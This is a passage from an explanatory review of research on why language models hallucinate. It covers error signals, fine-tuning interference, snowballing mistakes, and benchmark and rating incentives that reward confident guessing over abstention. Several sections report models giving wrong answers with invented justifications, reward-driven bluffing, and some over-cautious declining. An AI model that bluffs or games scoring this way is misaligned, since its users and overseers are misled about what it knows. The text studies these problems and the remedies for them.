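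The models also made almost no use of the familiarity signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of them about invented people, they declined twice and hedged once. The signal does not produce refusals unless training has connected the two. Even with that connection, a model that answered whenever a name was familiar would still have made most of the errors about Lewandowski and other famous athletes. Telling correct answers about famous athletes from wrong ones was much harder than telling famous names from invented ones, and no internal measure did it consistently.

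### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for a signal of the error itself. They worked with neurons, the individual units in a model's feed-forward layers, and measured each one's share of its layer's output:

contribution = size of the neuron's output / size of the layer's output

For each of six models, researchers sampled ten answers to every question in a trivia collection. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer. They then trained a classifier to predict false answers from the neurons' contributions. Training penalised the classifier for each neuron it used, so it ended up using fewer than 0.1% of them. The table shows its accuracy, with the accuracy of a classifier using the same number of randomly chosen neurons in brackets.

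| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
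| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The selected neurons, which the study calls H-neurons, clearly carry information about errors, including in the largest model. But random neurons also predicted errors better than chance in nearly every test, so a large part of the signal is spread across the network. The correlation also doesn't show that H-neurons cause the errors.

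Gao and colleagues tested for causation by multiplying the neurons' activity by factors from zero to three. Stronger activity generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, such as cats having feathers, follow misleading context, abandon a correct answer when challenged, and obey harmful instructions. The researchers interpret this as a general tendency to comply at the expense of truth. The effects were modest, with compliance rising at an average slope of 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of the multiplier, compliance rose over the whole range by about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones.

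In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) ran a replication on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Their classifiers also predicted errors, but switching off neurons had little effect. Switching off nine in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, and switching off seven in the medical model lowered its accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. The researchers take these small but statistically significant drops as support for a causal role.

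That reading seems generous. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered Gemma's accuracy to 48.2%, more than half of the drop seen with the selected neurons. If the selected neurons caused false answers, we might also expect switching them off to raise accuracy. The scoring treated refusals as wrong, so extra refusals could explain the fall, but so could slight damage to the model.

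The replication also casts doubt on the idea that these particular neurons are special. The method selected 22 neurons in Gemma across three sets of questions, and 19 of them had activity closely correlated with that of neurons it left out. Repeating the selection on resampled data often picked different neurons, and no neuron appeared in all three sets.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on six kinds of task. Classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on the kind of task they were trained on, but only 0.563 on the others. This is compatible with the successful transfer from trivia to biomedical questions, because the six tasks included moral judgements, the sentiment of financial news and security flaws in code. Mistakes on these tasks are often failures of judgement or analysis, so there is little reason to expect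 them to share an internal signature with factual errors such as a wrong birthday.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

Fine-tuning, the further training developers use to adapt a model, can also make it give false answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied how many of the training examples contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples more slowly than those that matched what it had already learned. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion.

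A common explanation is that when training rewards a model for giving definite answers about facts it lacks, the model may learn to give definite answers whether or not it knows them. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work that fits this idea. When fine-tuned models received unfamiliar questions, they imitated the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in their training data. If so, pairing such examples with "I don't know" should encourage refusals, much as Llama's developers intended.

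Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a different cause for at least some of the errors: learning new facts can make a model get wrong what it previously got right. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it had already learned and 8,000 new ones. Its accuracy on other familiar facts first reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new material. When they left out the new facts, accuracy stayed high.

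To find out why, the researchers taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", while others had random identifiers. A general habit of guessing should grow equally in both cases, since the model was equally ignorant of all the places. Instead, the damage depended on how closely the internal representation of the new name resembled those of real cities. These are the results for 10,000 new facts:

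| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on familiar facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new facts, performance fell by 39 points when the facts used realistic names and by no more than four when they used random identifiers, so limited storage space is also an unlikely cause.

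Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory, in which learning one fact changes the scores of possible answers to questions about another:

change in score = learning rate × effect on that answer × overlap between the two names

When a model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its score for "Greece" as the location of Milan also rises, because it represents the two names similarly. After enough such changes, "Greece" can overtake "Italy". The theory predicts which names do more damage but not how much more.

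This is strong causal evidence that new facts interfere with old ones. It doesn't rule out the bad habit, because the accuracy figures cover only facts the model had already learned. A model could forget some of these facts and also become more likely to answer questions about people it has never encountered.

The interference is largely avoidable. Self-distillation keeps an early copy of the model and penalises the new version for departing from the copy's probabilities. This cut the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned almost all the new facts. Updating only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. On Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions for training assistants, accuracy on familiar facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 when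 only the attention layers changed.

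## How an early mistake carries through a long output

A model that answers a question it should have declined usually keeps writing. Each new token depends on all the text so far, including the model's own output, so a wrong first claim becomes evidence for the next claim.

In an invented example, someone asks a model when and why a small town's railway station opened. It opened in 1872 to serve a mine, but the model has learned little about the town and gives 1872 a probability of 60% and 1915 a probability of 40%. The chance that it then writes that the station opened to move troops is 5% if it wrote 1872, but 70% if it wrote 1915, because the First World War was under way that year. Before the model picks a date, the chance of the troop explanation is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 31%.

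Sampling happens to pick 1915, which raises the chance of a military reason to 70%, and the model writes that the station opened in 1915 to move troops. The date and the reason seem to support each other, but the model derived the reason from the date. If it had picked 1872, the same dependence would have made the correct reason more likely.

Sun and colleagues explain this with their account of associations, in which wrong text in the context strengthens the association with further wrong output. Training may also contribute, because in pretraining the model always continues text from its training data, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes.

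### Defending a wrong first answer

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The third listed 12 one-way flights and asked whether they connected two cities. The correct answer in the second and third sets was always no.

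| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims it recognised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 88.4% | 94.3% |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 began their answers with "Yes" or "No" over 95% of the time, and gave a supporting explanation for every wrong answer. GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 9677 is not divisible by 13. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims on average, but only 37% of its false factorisations.

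A model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, and these questions take several steps, so the first word was largely a guess. When the questions included "Let's think step by step", the average error rate fell from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. Committing to an answer early therefore seems to have caused most of the errors. Even so, 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors involved a false claim that it could identify as false when asked about it separately.

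The exact rates depend on the design of the test. Every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a model that leaned towards the opposite answer would do worse than chance, as GPT-4 did. A model also always had to answer "No" to recognise a false claim, which favours a model that tends to say no in such checks.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in long reasoning. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, they gave 2,500 problems to two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. A larger model located the first hallucination in each failed attempt and turned any false fact into a separate question. In nearly 70% of the cases with hallucinations, the small model then answered that question correctly. Some of these answers may have been lucky, since a model that gets a fact right half the time could fail once and succeed on the retry. The test also shows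 only that the model could do better without the surrounding text, not that an earlier mistake caused the false claim.

### Mistakes in a model's own history

Experiments that alter the text a model is shown as its own earlier output provide more direct evidence. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of many common words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without reasoning first. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the seven models in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

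The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. They scored each addition separately, so a wrong total carried over did not count as a new mistake. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect after a correct history but still did worse after a faulty one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this drop in accuracy comes from the same ability that lets a model follow correct examples in a prompt.

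When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors did not lower accuracy.

Without such reasoning, a single error can persist indefinitely. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a series of records and number each one. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number, although the jump was visible in the text. When Serval added an external check, a reminder of the correct count before each later message, all 20 runs recovered within two steps.

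### What a 1% error rate adds up to

If every step has an error probability e, and errors are independent, the probability that n steps are all correct is

P(no errors) = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per step | No errors in 10 steps | In 100 steps | In 1,000 steps | Length at which half of outputs contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

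In 2023, Yann LeCun used this argument to predict that models which write one token at a time would fail on long outputs, as Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) recount in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. Sinha and colleagues are more hopeful. They conclude from the same formula that raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9%, which looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, lets a model complete tasks about ten times longer.

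Errors are often not independent, because one mistake leads to others. Suppose 100 outputs of 100 steps each contain 100 errors in total. If the errors occur independently, about 37 outputs have none. If they come in groups of five within the same output, there are only 20 groups, and about 82 outputs have none. For the same average error rate, snowballing therefore leaves more outputs without errors but makes the faulty ones much worse.

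Steps also differ in importance. Arbuzov and colleagues separate a small number k of key tokens, such as names and logical connectives, from the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If the other tokens are almost always right, whether an output is correct depends almost entirely on its key tokens. With a 5% error rate on key tokens, an output with nine of them is correct 63% of the time, and one with 20 is correct 36% of the time, however long it is. This avoids LeCun's conclusion only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that it does, but they also cite evidence that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text are key. If that share holds at every length, the chance of a correct output still falls exponentially with length, but more slowly. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula together.

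The simple calculation also assumes that the model never repairs a mistake. If it fixed 90% of its errors before building on them, the effective error rate would fall from 1% to 0.1% per step, and about 90% of 100-step outputs would be correct.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add correctly in a single turn at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent and it never corrected any, it could make only about one error per 10,000 steps to achieve that result. These models date from 2025, so the figures don't show the current limit.

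### Longer reasoning on factual questions

Reasoning helps models answer even simple factual questions, which is surprising because a birthday can't be worked out in steps as arithmetic can. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the tenth king of Nepal. It gave a wrong name without reasoning, but the right one after listing the kings in order. Recalling related facts seems to make the answer easier to retrieve. Extra computation also helps. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning.

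The recalled facts may be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with web searches and compared attempts that contained a false fact with attempts that did not. They did not count a wrong final answer as a false fact.

| Questions | Correct answers when all recalled facts were true | When at least one was false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

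Hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains part of this gap. Among attempts at the same question, those with false facts still did worse, but the difference looked much smaller. Choosing only attempts with true facts raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. So a false step does some harm, but much less than the raw comparison suggests.

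More reasoning can also make a model more likely to answer questions it would otherwise decline. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models without web access and told most of them to answer only when sure. On SimpleQA, higher reasoning effort increased the share of questions answered wrongly by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 25 for the open model gpt-oss-20b. About 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more reasoning, but it declined to answer 93% of the questions it no longer got wrong.

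In one case, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about when a researcher had received an honour began with "maybe in 2005", added invented supporting details, and ended up at "fairly sure". Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They also report that wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through low-effort reasoning and 17% of the way through high-effort reasoning. This is weak evidence of earlier commitment at high effort, because the high-effort reasoning was over eight times as long, so 17% of it may well be more text than 46% of the low-effort reasoning.

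The two studies are compatible, because reasoning can make a stored fact easier to retrieve but can't supply one the model never learned. Zhao and colleagues also found that some reasoning can be better than none, but the benefit levels off as the reasoning gets longer.

### Recovering from a wrong step

Reasoning models often recover from a mistake that someone else inserts into their reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, added wrong steps, false facts and irrelevant text to the reasoning of nine open models. The models usually still reached the right answer, though less often when the change came early. Rewording the reasoning without changing its content also lowered accuracy, apparently because it removed expressions of doubt such as "wait". Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions could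 more than triple the length of the reasoning.

These results probably overstate how well the models recover from their own mistakes, because all nine had already solved every test problem. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, compared inserted and natural errors on school-level word problems. After an inserted arithmetic mistake, three models based on DeepSeek-R1 finished their reasoning with the wrong result but then gave the right final answer in 55–78% of all cases. Without any insertion, the smallest of the three finished its reasoning with a wrong result on 17.5% of the problems, and its final answer was right in only about one in nine of those cases. Natural errors tend to occur on problems that are hard for the model, so it is less likely to correct them.

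*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on inserted mistakes learned to correct those mistakes but not their own. Recovery also depends on the kind of task. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary assistants on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but less often on a test of logical reading. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a long surrounding context makes models check their work less often and less effectively.

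### Drift in world models

A world model predicts what a camera or game screen will show after a given action, so a robot or game-playing program can plan ahead. An encoder compresses the current image into a list of numbers, a dynamics model predicts how an action will change them, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. To predict further ahead, the dynamics model uses its own prediction as input, much as a language model continues from its own text.

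Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained such a model on 200 simulated control tasks and found three kinds of hallucination:

- The encoder and decoder can misrepresent the scene before any prediction begins. Given an unfamiliar maze, they may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.
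- The dynamics model can ignore the action and predict a plausible future that would look much the same whatever the player did.
- A longer prediction can drift into impossible events, such as the ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Fresh observations can limit the drift. In the planning tests, the program planned 32 steps ahead but replanned from the real scene every 16 steps. This works much like Serval's reminder, but it doesn't help if the encoder makes the same error on the new image.

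Hansen and Wang found three warning signs. The first is a large change when the model decodes a prediction and encodes it again. The second is a prediction that keeps shifting during noise removal, which resembles the sign Aithal and colleagues found in image models. The third is disagreement between predictions that start from different random noise. After Hansen and Wang adjusted for the amount of movement in the scene, each sign had a correlation of about −0.80 with the accuracy of the predicted video.

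The errors were concentrated in situations the training data rarely covered, much as language models make more errors on rare facts. The 20 tasks with the most data supplied 26% of the training frames, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. Further training that gave every task equal weight improved all three warning signs and made predictions more accurate. But the main comparison was with the model before this extra training, so some of the gain may come from training for longer.

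The researchers also collected new data for ten unfamiliar tasks, recording 50 attempts at each. In one version, the program chose actions for which the first warning sign predicted a hallucination. The scores measure how well it then performed the tasks, from 0 to 1.

| New training data | Task score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Attempts with no actions | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen by the warning sign | 0.325 |
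| Expert program | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | 0.390 |

Adding random data made the program worse at the tasks, even though it made the predicted video more accurate. What the new data covers therefore matters as much as its quantity. Each score rests on only three attempts per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. "Preventable" is also too strong for these results, which show fewer errors, not their elimination, in a fairly small model of 350 million parameters. Hansen and Wang leave open whether the method works for much larger models or for real robots with noisy sensors.

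## Why training and testing reward confident guessing

An early error can't spread through an answer if the model declines to guess. But most tests of language models score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students guessing on a hard exam and argue that current tests keep models in this exam mode all the time.

### Guessing when mistakes cost nothing

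Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average, so it beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. On 10,000 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that picks dates at random will score about 27 points and make about 9,973 errors, while a model that always abstains will score zero.

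The same applies when developers use such scores in post-training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's answers with known solutions, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Suppose the model guesses on a share g of the questions it is unsure about, abstains on the rest, and has a probability p of guessing correctly. Its average reward on those questions is g × p, so guessing more always raises the reward, even if p is only 1%.

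Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked the questions once as written and once with an instruction to guess when unsure because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
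| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. With it, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, so its lower score had come from caution rather than from knowing less. The instruction made GPT-5-mini answer about another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed the same, fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, and most of its abstentions had been sensible.

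### How a penalty changes the best choice

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points. Guessing earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L)

The last column shows the average score for answering when the chance of being right is 60%.

| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Average score at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
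| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A small penalty for wrong answers is enough to discourage blind guessing. It has to exceed 1/364 of a point for a random birthday and 1/3 of a point for a multiple-choice question with four options. A larger penalty is needed to discourage answers that are probably right but not certain.

A test can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0.75 and an error scores 0, a model should again answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. Either rule helps only if the model can estimate that chance.

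The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the situation. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of an elevator. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any positive penalty L fits that ranking, so the ranking doesn't determine when a model should answer.

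### What the popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards. The benchmarks include the multiple-choice exams MMLU-Pro and GPQA, several sets of mathematics and reasoning problems, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. Nine of the ten give essentially no credit for "I don't know".

The exception is WildBench, in which language models grade answers to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair response that may contain factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A model that admits it doesn't know could therefore score lower than one that makes up part of its answer.

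Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well each model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues object that a model could get every question wrong, state 0% confidence each time, and still be perfectly calibrated. This is a fair objection to using calibration to measure false answers, but those answers would not be confident errors, and they would do little harm to a reader who heeds the 0%.

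Some tests on the list may not need to penalise errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), an announcement from a company that tests AI models, argues that a model should never make up facts, but that in work such as coding an attempt that might fail can still be useful. A programmer can run a patch and discard it if it fails, but a reader can't tell that a date is false just by reading it.

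The review shows what the benchmarks reward, but not how much they influence training. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The influence is plausible, since developers publish these scores and use them to choose between models, but nobody outside the companies can measure it. There are also counterexamples, such as GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most SimpleQA questions even though that lowered its accuracy.

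### An experiment with stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question itself. A closed rubric leaves the model to guess the rule. To compare their effects, they asked whether each kind of test would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
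3. If they agree, the user gets the first answer. If they don't, the user gets "I don't know".

The researchers tested this method in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models. Each cell in the table shows the average score without the method, followed by the score with it.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
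| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the method lowers for every model. But the method also reduces the share of wrong answers, which is the first column minus the second. That share fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok and from 30% to 20% for Claude. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the method, even though it cut GPT-5's errors by two-thirds.

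Stating the penalty helped even without the method. It raised Grok's score at L = 1 from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as the method achieved on its own. Claude, by contrast, declined about a third of the questions when it had no instruction, so the closed test understated its knowledge. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to guess.

With the open rubric, the method improved every model's score at all four penalties, including L = 0. Abstaining is pointless at L = 0, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers when they disagreed, instead of declining. A developer could do the same under a closed rubric and would probably gain a little accuracy too. The advantage of the open rubric is that one system can guess when a question's scoring favors guessing and abstain when it doesn't.

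With one exception, the models declined more questions as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too many. Without the method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that checking whether a model's answers agree can miss consistent errors. It also notes that a wrong answer isn't necessarily a random guess, since models also reproduce common human misconceptions. A scoring rule that discourages guessing does little to reduce errors made with high confidence.

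### Users who state no penalty

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it has to be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics have an advantage here because they are closer to real use. A model could learn to follow stated thresholds perfectly and still guess confidently when a question doesn't state one.

An open rubric is still useful where someone can set the threshold in advance. For example, a company that offers a medical assistant could state the threshold in the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Otherwise, the model has to work out from the question how much an error would matter. Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed tests could measure this ability by using penalties suited to each context, though people would have to agree on how bad each error is.

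Their scoring also has only three outcomes: correct, wrong and no answer. Many good answers fall in between, such as "I would guess 1872, but check the local archive". A model that learned only from such scores might become good at deciding when to refuse without getting better at expressing partial doubt, which users often need.

### How ratings can favour an assured tone

Much of what assistants write, such as advice and explanations, has no answer key. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which one they will prefer. A common formula is

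P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Suppose two answers make the same claim, one flatly and one with "I think", and 60% of raters prefer the flat one. The formula then gives the flat answer a reward higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

That looks small, but training can amplify it. Developers usually train the assistant to earn a high reward without departing too far from its earlier behaviour. A setting called β controls how strongly they hold it back, and the best balance between the two goals multiplies the odds of the flat wording by e^(0.41/β). If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, so an assistant that used each wording half the time would end up using the flat one about 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum but pushes in the same direction, so a mild preference among raters can lead the assistant to use the flat wording almost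 every time.

The amplification can also affect which answer the model chooses. If raters slightly prefer "Vienna" to "Prague" because it sounds more familiar, training will make the model more likely to answer "Vienna" even though the evidence for it hasn't changed. This may be one reason the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues studied were overconfident.

Raters discourage confident guessing when they catch errors. For example, an assured answer might gain 0.41 when the rater notices nothing wrong and lose 2 when the rater spots an error. If the model is right half the time, an assured answer gains 0.17 on average when raters spot 20% of the errors, but loses 0.31 when they spot 60%. Ratings are therefore most likely to encourage bluffing on obscure or technical questions, where checking is slow and the model is also most likely to be wrong.

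*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more users trusted it, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". Offering users a way to verify the claims made them more sceptical. The study tested a conversational manner rather than an assured one, and ordinary users rather than paid raters, so it supports only the general point that style can sway people's judgement of content.

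Replacing the raters with language models doesn't solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that these models sometimes accept long but incorrect answers, even in mathematics, where an answer is clearly right or wrong.

### Training that rewards "I don't know"

The obvious remedy is to reward models for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) does this within reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without badly damaging performance, particularly in larger models. Training a model on examples of abstention first could also help it learn when to decline, if done carefully.

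The reward for abstaining, like the penalty for a wrong answer in a test, determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining 0.3, the model gains by declining whenever its chance of being right is below 30%. If abstaining earns 0.5, a model that is right 40% of the time and equally confident in its right and wrong answers does best by declining every question. A larger model may be better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which would explain why it loses less.

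### Questions about images that were not there

Models sometimes bluff when they are missing an input rather than knowledge. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a test that removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. OpenAI's earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

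Here the model only has to detect that its input contains no picture, which doesn't require knowing a rare fact. Training that always includes an image and rewards only answers does little to teach a model to report that one is missing. The fall from 86.7% to 9% shows that answering anyway is not a fixed property of language models, but it doesn't show which change was responsible, since the two models differ in many ways.

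### Knowledge and the willingness to guess

A model can know a great deal and still guess too often. The benchmark AA-Omniscience measures the two separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without web access or other tools, after an instruction to answer only if confident because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two of the measures are

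hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting had an accuracy of 57%, then the highest on the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). Its hallucination rate was 86%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 86% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Out of every 100 questions, it got 57 right and about 37 wrong, for a net score of about 20.

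Some reports misread the hallucination rate. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* divides 86 by 57 to get 1.51 false answers for every correct one. The correct figure is 37 divided by 57, or about 0.65. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, treats the 4.2% for Google's model as a share of all factual questions, but also reports that the model got at least 45% of the questions right. It was therefore wrong on at most 2.3% of all questions.

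That low rate appears to belong to Gemini 4 Carbon's medium effort setting, for which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 58% accuracy and an 11% hallucination rate at high effort. At that setting, the model answered about as many questions correctly as GPT-5.5 had, but it answered about 5% of all questions wrongly, compared with GPT-5.5's 37%. The two results come from different versions of the test. The newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the change is unlikely to have improved Gemini's results.

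The next table compares models on the newer version only. The accuracy of Opus 5.5, the hallucination rate of Fable 5.2, the shares of wrong answers and the last two columns are calculated from the published figures. The last two columns apply the larger penalties from earlier in this section.

| Model and effort | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score (L = 1) | L = 3 | L = 9 |
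|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | 57% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | 4.6% | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65% | 50% | 17% | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | 2.1% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

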